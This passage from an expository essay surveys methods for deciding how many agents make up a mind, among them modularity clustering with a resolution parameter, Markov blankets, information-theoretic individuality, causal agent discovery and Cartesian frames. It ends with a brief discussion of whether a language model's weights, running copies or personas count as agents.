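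Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes his two main findings. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them "in only an aggregate way", so once the temperature within a room has evened out, a single thermometer reading is all that people in neighbouring rooms need to know about it. Simon thought that few conceivable systems have this property but that many real ones do. For example, employees mostly deal with people in their own department, and the bonds within a molecule are mostly stronger than those between molecules.

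To apply this measure to a mind, we would look at how fast a disturbance spreads. An insult from her boss might sour all the woman's thoughts about work within minutes, but not affect her thoughts about her holiday until evening. Her thoughts about work would then form one cluster and those about the holiday another, at least for predictions about that afternoon. For predictions about the following month, it might be better to treat them as one cluster. Similarly, each cubicle in Simon's building is a separate unit for the first few minutes, each room is one after a few hours, and the whole building is one after a week.

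The method works less well when effects are out of proportion to their causes. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that such non-linear effects make it hard to disentangle the influence of connected subsystems. For example, a memory that rarely comes to mind has weak ties to everything else on average, but when it does, it may determine what a person does that day. Averaging over days when the memory doesn't come to mind would put it in the wrong cluster.

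The amount of interaction between two parts also doesn't show whether they are helping or fighting each other. A couple in the middle of a divorce may affect each other more than either affects anyone else. They are worth studying together, since nobody could predict what one will do without watching the other. But it would be odd to call them one agent, because no single set of aims fits what they do, and the same is true of the planner and the sleeper.

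### Six motives

A small example shows how much the resolution matters. Suppose the woman has six motives, and two motives are linked whenever satisfying one helps to satisfy the other. Finishing her report, winning promotion and earning more money all help each other, so they form a triangle. Sleeping longer, feeling calm and staying healthy form a second triangle. A seventh link joins the two triangles, because having more money would make her feel calmer.

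One could group these motives by eye. For larger networks, researchers often use a score called modularity, which compares the links inside clusters with the number one would expect by chance. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, describes a version with a resolution setting, here called g:

Q = sum over clusters of [internal links/m − g × (total degree/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, and a motive's degree is the number of links it has. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The second term, when g is 1, is the share that would fall there if the network were rewired at random but each motive kept its degree. Without the second term, putting every motive in one cluster would always score best, since no link would then cross a border.

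Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its motives have two links and the third has three, so its total degree is 7. At g = 1, each triangle therefore scores 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and the two together score 0.357. The alternatives score lower at g = 1, but not at every value of g.

| Grouping | g = 0.2 | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.800 | 0 | −2.000 |
| Two triangles | 0.757 | 0.357 | −0.643 |
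| Three pairs | 0.359 | 0.082 | −0.612 |
| Two pairs and two single motives | 0.235 | 0.031 | −0.480 |
| Six single motives | −0.035 | −0.173 | −0.520 |

The three pairs are report and promotion, money and calm, and sleep and health. The best grouping has one cluster when g is below 2/7, two when g is between 2/7 and 7/3, four when g is between 7/3 and 7/2, and six, one for each motive, when g is above 7/2. In the four-cluster grouping, money and calm are each in a cluster of their own. So if each cluster is an agent, the woman contains one, two, four or six agents depending on the choice of g, even though nothing about her changes.

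One can also judge each cluster separately. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) counts a set as a natural community when its own score at g = 1 is above zero. Both triangles pass this test. Money and calm are linked, but they fail as a pair because both have stronger connections elsewhere. The full set of six motives also fails because it scores exactly zero.

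But a cluster can also appear or disappear because of changes in an unconnected part of the network. Suppose the woman takes up some unrelated hobbies, which add motives with 18 links among themselves and none to these six. The network now has 25 links. At g = 1, the two triangles score 0.2008 separately and 0.2016 merged, so the best grouping merges them, and her work motives and rest motives now count as one agent.

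This is a small case of a general problem. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2008), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that maximising modularity can miss even obvious clusters if they are below a certain size, which depends on the number of links in the whole network. Real networks often contain clusters of very different sizes, so many small ones may be missed, according to *Community detection in graphs* (2009). Raising g helps to find them but doesn't fully solve the problem, according to *Relating modularity maximization and stochastic block models in multilayer networks* (2018). A value of g high enough to detect a small phobia might well split a large ambition into several clusters. This is awkward for subagent models because there is no reason to expect the parts of a mind to be the same size.

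### What could fix the resolution

Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, wrote that no principle known in advance selects the right setting. Newman later offered one. He proved that finding the grouping with the highest Q is equivalent to fitting a simple statistical model of where the links fall. In this model, links inside clusters are a times as common as random rewiring would make them, and links between clusters are b times as common. The right resolution is then

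g = (a − b)/(ln a − ln b)

The values of a and b are rarely known in advance, so Newman starts with a guess for g, finds the best grouping, estimates a and b from it, calculates a new g, and repeats until g stops changing. For the six motives, starting at g = 1 gives the two triangles. They contain six links, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so a is 1.71. One link runs between them, again compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so b is 0.29. The formula then gives g = 0.80. The two triangles are still the best grouping at that value, so the procedure stops. If the procedure starts at g = 3, where the best grouping has four clusters, the estimate falls to 1.04 and then to 0.80.

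Newman estimated values of 0.78 for a karate club with two factions, 2.27 for a network of American college football teams with 11 groups, and 3.63 for a network of student emails with 26 groups, so the usual choice of 1 is normally wrong. But he also showed that the method treats all clusters as statistically alike and favours clusters of similar size. If one of the woman's subagents is a tightly connected group of fears and another is a loose collection of ambitions, the method may get both wrong. It also isn't guaranteed to find the right answer for a real network, which probably didn't arise in the way the model assumes.

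Fitting a model uses prediction to choose how many subagents to posit. A psychologist could do this more directly by hiding part of the woman's diary, guessing the missing choices with models of one, two or four subagents, and keeping the number that guesses best. If two guessed best, that would be a good reason to prefer two. The test would also discourage adding subagents to explain each oddity after the fact, because subagents fitted to accidents in the visible part of the diary won't help predict the hidden part.

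Stability gives some further support for two clusters. The two triangles remain the best grouping as g rises about eightfold, from 2/7 to 7/3, and at g = 1 they are still the best grouping if any one of the seven links is removed. Stability over time is harder to establish, since the woman may have different motives next year. If the same two clusters appear in her diary every month, they are more likely to reflect something about her than about the week in which she filled it in.

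When prediction and stability don't settle where to draw the boundaries, the choice depends on what the answer is for. Her employer can treat her as one agent because the employer only needs to know whether she will arrive by nine. A therapist trying to help her sleep may need to treat her as two, or may need to know about money and calm in particular, since a pay rise is the only thing in this network that would please both sides.

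### Markov blankets

The link between money and calm is the only path between the triangles, so a change in one triangle can affect the other only through those two motives. Researchers can also define such a border using probability, without first deciding which links to draw. A Markov blanket, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables that screens off the variables inside it from those outside. Once the blanket's state is known, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside.

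In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. For the woman's tiredness at six, one cause is when she went to bed, and one effect is whether she gets up. The alarm is another cause of her getting up, so it belongs to the blanket too, even though it doesn't affect her tiredness. It matters because her still being in bed at seven is good evidence of tiredness only if the alarm rang. Someone who knows her bedtime, whether the alarm rang and whether she got up learns nothing more about her tiredness from hearing how much work she did.

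A Markov blanket may contain unnecessary variables. *Decoupled Causal Discovery* (2026) reserves the term Markov boundary for a blanket that contains none, and criticizes earlier work for sometimes conflating the two.

When the causes are unknown, we have to find the blanket from data. A common approach first adds variables that carry further information about the target, until no variable outside the set does. It then removes any member that the others make redundant. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) improves on this for variables that are informative only in combination. For instance, a sister's visit might make the woman stay up late when they are getting along and go to bed early when they are not. Knowing only about the visit, or only about how they are getting along, may not help us predict her bedtime, but knowing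 both helps a lot. The paper's algorithm looks for such cases by testing each variable alongside sets of up to k others.

Large systems with complicated relationships remain difficult. According to *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026), common ways of scoring a candidate boundary assume that the variables are discrete or linearly related. The paper uses a neural network to avoid these assumptions. All these algorithms still start from a variable someone has already chosen. They can find what screens off the woman's tiredness from everything else, but they can't determine whether her tiredness belongs with her wish for calm.

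Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, tried to find objects and their boundaries together. They point out that every small piece of a physical system has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one doesn't make something an object. There are also far too many possible blankets to check each one. Their algorithm therefore looks for a division that makes the behaviour of the whole system simple to describe.

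The algorithm labels every element as inside, boundary or environment. It assumes that a few hidden quantities summarise each region, and that the inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. It starts from a guess, estimates the hidden quantities, uses them to revise the labels, and repeats. Labels can change over time, although an element has to pass through the boundary on its way in or out. The algorithm can thus follow a flame along a fuse, even though the flame's material keeps changing. Modelling a protective part such as Eric's might require this flexibility, since the part can change its excuses and still be the same part.

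Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of four others and sends the far one flying. An older method that assumes a fixed boundary always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm found two solutions. In the more common one, whichever balls are swinging form the object, and the still ones are its environment. In the other, the balls on the left and those on the right are two objects that act on each other through the still balls between them. Beck and Ramstead count this as a success because people also see the toy both ways. That is fair if the aim is to match human perception, but the algorithm doesn't settle how many objects there are, since its two solutions give different numbers.

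### Features of the model or of the thing

Markov blankets became popular in the study of minds largely through the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle is a mathematical framework that describes anything that persists as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy, so its behaviour looks like inference about its surroundings. The framework treats the blanket as the border between a thing and its environment. Some of Friston's followers have used it to argue about where a mind ends and whether the Earth's climate system is alive.

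Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model. A researcher can use it to find which variables she can ignore, and it may change if she picks different variables. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the surface through which an organism senses and acts. A researcher can calculate a Pearl blanket from her model, but to conclude that it is also a Friston blanket, she has to add an assumption about how the model relates to the world. Bruineberg and colleagues think that this assumption provides most of the support for the claim that the boundary is real.

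The woman's tiredness has the blanket it does because someone decided to record her bedtime, the alarm and whether she got up. The blanket might have been different if they had also recorded her blood sugar and the light in her bedroom. If they had recorded the activity of a million neurons, the word "tiredness" might not have appeared in the model.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the critics are making a mistake of their own. They argue that the free energy principle is a tool for modelling systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings. Someone who uses it this way is drawing a map of something that behaves like a map, and need not confuse the two. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence but concedes that this confusion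 is still possible in principle.

The reply successfully defends the method, but it gives up the claim that Bruineberg and colleagues were mostly worried about. If a blanket belongs to a useful model, finding one doesn't prove that the world contains a boundary there. The calculations in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, depend little on this dispute. They use Pearl's definition and the algorithm, and Friston's interpretation serves only as a reason to read the result as a physical surface.

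In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) prefer to treat the two readings as ends of a continuum. That seems reasonable for minds. A boundary that helps predict answers to one questionnaire is little more than a convenience, but one that reappears when different variables are used and still predicts what happens after someone intervenes has a better claim to be real. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues, however, that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling where the mind ends.

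A Pearl blanket is enough for a descriptive model of the woman's subagents. A mechanistic model needs more, because a blanket inferred from her diary entries can at best suggest where in her brain to look for the mechanisms.

### Individuals that carry information forward

A blanket describes a border, but that border need not last. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) define an individual by the information it carries from its past into its future. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living things without knowing what those things look like. The procedure starts with measurements over time, provisionally divides them into a system and its environment, and calculates how well each predicts the system's next state.

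Their measures use bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Autonomy, in its simplest form, is how many bits we learn about the system's next state from its present state. Non-closure is how many more we learn from the environment once we know the system's present state. An individual should have high autonomy and low non-closure. To find its border, we add variables to the system until they no longer improve predictions of its future. Adding someone's metabolism to a model of their movements helps a great deal, but adding another person's limbs probably doesn't.

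Suppose a woman is either for or against moving house, and changes her mind on exactly the days her brother rings, which he does at random on half of all days. Her opinion today doesn't help us predict her opinion tomorrow, so her autonomy is zero. Once we know her opinion today, whether he rings determines tomorrow's, so non-closure is one bit. If we count the calls as part of the system, autonomy rises to one bit and non-closure falls to zero. The procedure therefore puts her brother's phone calls inside the individual. One could defend this if he were running her life, but the result would be the same if he were ringing about something else.

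Krakauer and colleagues prove that autonomy never falls as the system grows, so their procedure relies on reaching a point where adding more variables doesn't increase autonomy. With real data there will nearly always be some tiny increase, so someone has to decide how small an increase to ignore, which amounts to choosing a resolution. They also warn that the choice of time scale matters, because the regularities may not show up over very short or very long periods.

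Copies are a problem here too, because two identical fears contain the same information and each predicts the other perfectly. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) solves this problem by changing one copy and checking whether the other is affected. The paper studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Two identical patterns on a grid count as separate if changing one has no effect on the other's future. This test would separate the football fans, since talking one of them out of his devotion to the club needn't affect the other. It would also work for the two fears of public speaking, though a therapist can't change a fear as precisely as Doubrovinski changes a cell.

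Doubrovinski's method also has a threshold, which sets how much a pattern may change from one step to the next and still count as the same individual. As the threshold varies, individuals appear, split and merge. Doubrovinski grades a split by the range of thresholds over which it lasts, rather than picking one value. In one example, a square pattern q cells wide turns into four separate individuals, and the range of thresholds over which this split lasts grows roughly as q². The division of a large pattern is therefore much harder to dismiss as an effect of the chosen threshold. By the same reasoning, the two triangles in the woman's network are better supported than the four clusters, because the triangles last over a wider range of g.

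### Overlap and nesting

Modularity, as defined above, puts each motive in exactly one cluster, which is often unrealistic. The woman's wish for money may serve both her career and her peace of mind, and her memory serves every part of her. Simon ran into the same problem in economics, where consumers have strong ties to nearly every industry, and he had to treat them as a special case.

One could instead let each motive belong to several clusters to different degrees. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gives an element a probability of having each label, but these probabilities represent uncertainty about whether money, for example, belongs to work or to rest, not partial membership in both. If money does belong to both, collecting more data will never resolve the question, because the assumption that it belongs to only one is false. Overlap also makes it harder to count agents. Two subagents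 that share one motive are clearly two, but if they share nine motives out of ten, it might be simpler to speak of one subagent that is sometimes undecided.

Nesting is easier to accommodate. In the woman's network at g = 3, report and promotion form a pair within the work triangle, which is part of the whole network. Krakauer and colleagues expect individuals to contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles, and treat individuality as a matter of degree. An ant colony can count as an individual even though its members walk about separately and most of them never reproduce. Bennett similarly describes a human being as something that organs, or cells, do together, with the organs as a level between the cells and the person.

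So the woman may be one agent made of two. But a computer will produce nested clusters from almost any data, including noise, so a level is worth keeping only if it improves some prediction. In her network, the pair of report and promotion appears only when g is above 7/3, and nothing in the example suggests that treating that pair as an agent would help anyone predict her behaviour.

### Why some borders are sharp

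If clusters come in degrees, it is puzzling that so many agents seem to have definite edges. Countries define their borders to the nearest metre, and clubs keep exact lists of their members. Ngo suggests that agents keep sharp borders because they are easier to defend. When everyone knows where the border is, everyone knows when an intruder has crossed it and when to respond. If the border were vague, intruders could move in gradually, and the defenders would never have an obvious moment to act.

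Ngo compares this to how computers store information. Small errors accumulate in a continuous signal, but a computer can remove them while they are still small by regularly rounding the signal to the nearest of a few fixed values. Human groups could easily keep a running score of how much each person belongs, but many have initiation rites that make someone a member all at once. Ngo thinks this might also be because sharp boundaries are easier to defend. He allows that the explanation depends on the kind of agent. A human body has to hold in water, so a fuzzy boundary may never have been possible for it.

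The idea fits some of the things people do to themselves. Ainslie's dieter can keep a rule against all desserts more easily than a rule against too many, because the first dessert plainly breaks it. Under the vaguer rule, she can argue that each dessert is still within the limit, and abandon the diet without noticing a lapse. Someone who protects an ideology by refusing to read anything from the other side may be doing something similar with beliefs.

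So far this is an analogy with a few well-chosen examples, and there are counterexamples, such as friendships and languages, which last for a long time with very vague edges. But the suggestion could be tested. If it is right, clusters that face rivals should have sharper borders than clusters that don't, and should keep the same members over a wider range of resolutions. Even then, a sharp border would be weak evidence of an agent, since an island has one too and supposing that the island has goals doesn't improve our predictions.

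## Testing whether a cluster is an agent

A cluster need not be an agent. A pebble is a cluster because its grains stick to one another far more strongly than to anything else, and nearly any resolution would give it the same border, but nobody predicts what a pebble will do by asking what it wants. The work motives and the rest motives in the woman's network might also form clusters that don't pursue anything. Finding out takes a further test, and researchers have proposed several.

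### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. One of the paper's examples is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Similarly, Eric's protective part seemed to have an aim because it would replace an excuse that stopped working.

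Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it heads left, its chance is 0.30, so it should head right. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will head left. It would also head left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped three times in four. If both changed, it would head right again, since it would usually slip to the left, where the cheese would usually be.

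An ordinary causal graph of this set-up has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The graph would look the same for a mouse that had no interest in cheese and always went right. So Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three variables, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. Moving the mouse to the left by hand changes its position once, but changing a mechanism affects every trial, so the mouse has time to learn about the change.

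The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and watches another while holding the rest fixed. If the second mechanism changes, she draws an arrow to it from the first. In the mouse example, arrows run from the ice and the cheese to the policy. No arrow runs into the ice, since moving the cheese, for example, doesn't change how slippery the ice is.

These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but the experimenter has to break some of the links to find out what it wants. If she hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model that she could cut off, so the mouse must want it for its own sake. She also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice makes no difference to where it goes. An arrow between mechanisms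 that passes both checks is a terminal arrow, which runs from something an agent wants to a decision the agent makes. Wants and decisions connected by terminal arrows belong to one agent, so the number of separate groups is the number of agents.

This rule gives a definite count of the agents in the woman with the alarm clock. If her decision at bedtime responds only to how an early start affects her work, and her decision at six responds only to how lying in affects her rest, she contains two agents. But if she also considers her rest at bedtime, terminal arrows run from rest to both decisions, and she counts as one. The method doesn't account for degrees of concern, so even a slight concern for rest at bedtime would make the planner and the sleeper one agent.

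Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism freely, which is easy with a simulated mouse but impossible for a therapist, who can't choose how a memory will affect a fear. The agents must also always respond to changes in the best possible way and never change their policy without a reason. Most people break this assumption. An example is someone who takes a month to notice a new train timetable. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* adds that people can change their policy after a single event, which makes it hard to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables.

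The method also assumes that different agents want different things. When a person and a robot assistant share a single goal, it counts them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake. This is the same problem that clustering by agreement had with the two football fans. The method can also miss an agent whose choices benefit it only by changing how someone else behaves, such as a man who does favours so that his neighbours will learn to return them.

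The result can also depend on how much of a thing's history the test includes. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat isn't an agent on this definition, although Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to it. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. The same may be true of some habits. If a child learns to keep quiet because it prevents arguments, the learning is aimed at preventing them, even if the adult's silence no longer responds to anything.

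### Goals against rules

The causal test requires experiments, whereas Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge a system only by watching it. They compare two descriptions of what it does. One treats it as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent that has a goal and mostly does whatever serves that goal best. If both descriptions are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

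P(agent, given the behaviour) = G/(G + R)

where G is how probable the behaviour would be if the system had a goal, averaged over the possible goals, and R is how probable it would be if the system followed a rule, averaged over the possible rules.

A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach the ground, because the second description would also have to explain why the stone takes a curved path. A rule describing a network from AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

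Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. There were about 280 trillion possible rules, each of which determined the triangle's next move from its previous move and whatever was in front of it. The researchers' published figures imply the following odds.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
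|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Rule | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Goal | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Goal | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Rule | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to get there. So a part of a mind could pursue its aim rather badly and still pass the test. The random path shows a weakness in the test, because neither "agent" nor "device" fits it. The formula allows only those two descriptions, so it gives the triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device.

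On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the rule fits this path much better than the goal description. If the agent may occasionally switch goals, the goal description fits better, by an even larger margin. The woman's case is very similar, since she seems to want work at bedtime and sleep at six. But a model in which one agent switches goals makes the same predictions as one in which two agents take turns. The comparison can therefore show that her behaviour is goal-directed, but not how many agents are involved.

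Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the goal-description test. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the rule for its behavior is already so short that a goal cannot improve on it. And a test based only on what a system actually does may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The two tests give different results for the AlphaGo network. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a clear case for the goal description, but if the rules of go changed, the network would keep playing the old game, so it fails the causal test unless one includes its training. The goal description is good enough for predicting the network's next move in an ordinary game. But a therapist wants to know what a part of her patient will do once something changes, and the causal test is better for that.

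*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a more permissive approach. It looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine as solving a decision problem under uncertainty, regardless of how the machine came to be built. The paper acknowledges that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way, though its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation.

### Awareness of the situation

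Ngo apparently uses a much stricter test. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports, from a personal communication with him, that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes.

For a part of a mind, the wider world includes the other parts. The sleeper passes the causal test if the woman starts getting up at six once building work next door makes lying in unpleasant. To pass Ngo's test, it would also have to deal with the planner, for example by making her feel at bedtime that putting the clock across the room is a bad idea. Even that could be ordinary learning if she had moved the clock the night before and had a miserable morning. A clever response to a threat she had never met before would be better evidence.

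Few of the parts discussed so far would pass this stricter test. The requirement also does not fit well with Ngo's own account of subagents as clusters of beliefs and goals, some of which concern only a single object. Such a cluster might be consistent yet contain no beliefs about the rest of the mind. Perhaps the stricter test should apply only to claims that parts bargain with, deceive or plan around one another, since those claims require a part to take the others into account.

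*Notes on Compositional Agency* describes the biologist Michael Levin as seeing no sharp line between agents and non-agents. In this view, a system with a certain degree of agency consists of parts with slightly less. That avoids the infinite regress, but it means that counting the agents in a person requires choosing a cut-off.

### What makes one agent part of another

Even if the planner and the woman both pass one of these tests, it isn't clear what makes the planner a part of her. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines subagents in terms of what each agent can do. Roughly, one agent is a subagent of another if its choices help determine what the other does.

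A frame is a table that describes a choice. The rows are the agent's possible acts, the columns are the possible states of its environment, which is everything else, and each cell is the outcome of that act in that state. For example, a woman as a whole can set the alarm or not, and get up at six or not, so she has four acts. Her environment has two states, because the trains may or may not be running. The planner in her controls only the alarm, so it has two acts. The sleeper's choice is part of the planner's environment, which therefore has four states, one for each combination of what the sleeper does and whether the trains run. The outcomes are the same in both tables. A footballer is related to her team in the same way, since her teammates are part of her environment.

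In a second case, the woman commits to setting the alarm every night. Her environment stays the same, but she loses two of her four acts. Garrabrant and colleagues count the woman after the commitment as a subagent of the woman before it.

In symbols, the smaller agent's frame is C = (A, E, ·), where A is its set of acts, E is the set of states of its environment, and a · e is the outcome of act a in state e. The larger agent's frame is D = (B, F, ⋆). To fit C into D, one needs a function g that turns each act in A into an act in B, and a function h that turns each state in F into a state in E. The outcomes have to agree:

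a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and every f in F.

C is a subagent of D if, for every state e in E, there is a pair of functions like this and a state f such that h(f) = e.

To check the planner, take the state in which the sleeper stays in bed and the trains are running. Let g add "stay in bed" to each of the planner's acts, and let h add it to each state of the trains. Both sides of the equation then describe the same morning, and h maps "trains running" to the state we started with. If the sleeper gets up instead, a different pair works. For the commitment, a single pair is enough, the one that leaves every act and state unchanged.

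So one definition covers both the player in a team and the agent after a commitment, which is part of Garrabrant's reason for treating them as the same idea. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every subagent is a combination of the two. Whenever C is a subagent of D, there is some agent in between, such that C is a member of it in the way a player is a member of a team, and it is D after a commitment. (Either step may change nothing.)

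Oddly, the definition allows two agents to be subagents of each other, as Garrabrant illustrates in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*. Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which can choose cake or pie. But if she commits to not asking Bob, she too can choose only cake or pie, so her table is the same as the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice, and we can't use the definition to determine which is the part and which is the whole.

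The framework also can't be used to tell an agent from a pebble. Its tables contain no beliefs or wants, although Garrabrant and colleagues hope to add probability and utility. Swapping the rows and columns of the woman's table gives another valid frame, in which the trains are the agent. The framework describes how agents fit inside one another, but we need another test to identify the agents first.

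### Parts and wholes of the same type

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar complaint in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), saying that Cartesian frames are better at representing actions than beliefs, goals or intentions. He wants a theory that does for agents composed of other agents what game theory did for cooperation and conflict.

Kulveit requires the theory to treat parts and wholes as the same type of thing. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent and can't be a member of a larger group. Wentworth's pizza committee arguably fails too, because its members have utility functions but the committee doesn't. Kulveit also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals at every level, and to cover conflicts between levels, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal or gains power at their expense.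 Eventually, he would like it to express what it means for a person to be kind to her own parts.

No theory yet does all this, and Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of when a collection of agents is itself an agent. For now, he asks whether the intentional stance is useful for both the collection and its members.

A reader's comment on *Hierarchical Agency* offers a toy model. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and wants would make it the single best choice. Suppose both players toss. Each might be trying to match the other while believing that the other would see through any fixed choice and do the opposite. Tossing would then be the single best choice, so each player shows intent. As a pair, however, they have no opponent. Tossing two coins gives them the average value of the four possible results,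 and choosing the best of the four is always at least as good. Whatever the pair wants, tossing is never its single best choice, so the pair shows no intent. If both players choose heads, the pair does show intent, because it might want exactly that result.

The example is small, but it is a clear case of two agents that don't form a third. Whether they form one depends on their choices, so the answer could change between occasions even with the same players. That seems right for people, who can act as a team one day and fall out the next.

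### Whether there is a fact about the number

All these tests depend on choices that someone makes beforehand. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to serve the goal. They then argue that each of the four conditions depends on a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what counts. (This is a different kind of frame from Garrabrant's tables.)

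Whether a stick counts as part of the person feeling her way with it depends on what one is studying. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the model includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless some principle rules out such trivial goals. Whether a system adapts depends on what kind of change counts. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for responding must change.

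This shows that "how many agents are there?" is incomplete without a frame of reference, much like "how fast is she moving?" asked about someone walking down a train. Some answers may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain. Counting the woman's left shoe as a separate agent, for example, would not help predict anything.

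Modellers using different frames can still find the same agent. Kenton and colleagues describe three people modelling the making of a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and finds that the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. The second leaves out the blueprint, so the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out the readings, so the thermometer becomes the goal. They disagree about what to call a decision, but each finds one agent, the designer.

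The number of agents does change in another of their examples, a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents, since the actor aims for high predictions from the critic and the critic aims for accurate ones. In a coarser model, there is one agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. Someone repairing the critic needs the detailed model, but the coarser one is enough for someone concerned with how the system will affect its surroundings. So there are facts about the number of agents, but only relative to a particular frame, and a count is meaningless unless the frame is specified.

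### Counting agents in a language model

Most reasonable frames give the same count for people. Kulveit notes in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that nobody asks whether Reinhold Messner's body, his mind or his love of mountaineering reached the top of Everest. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is more like Pando, the aspen grove in Utah that the essay is named after. Pando can be counted as one organism or many, because its roughly 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system, but cutting one down leaves the others standing.

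Training a language model fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. A company can run the same weights in many conversations at once, and they can produce different personas, such as a polite assistant or a scheming villain. The candidates for the agent therefore include the weights, each running copy and each persona. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews these and several others.

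The weights do badly on most of the tests. They don't change during a conversation, and no simple set of wants predicts everything they produce for different users. On the causal test, Kenton and colleagues would count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. The hardware also does badly, because one conversation may move from a computer in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip may handle several conversations at once.

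A running copy, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, is a stronger candidate. Suppose a user tells it that the "delete" command now only moves files to an archive. A capable model may start to use the command more freely, even though its weights haven't changed. It has then adapted to a change in what its actions do, so it passes the causal test if we count the text it has read as part of what determines its policy.

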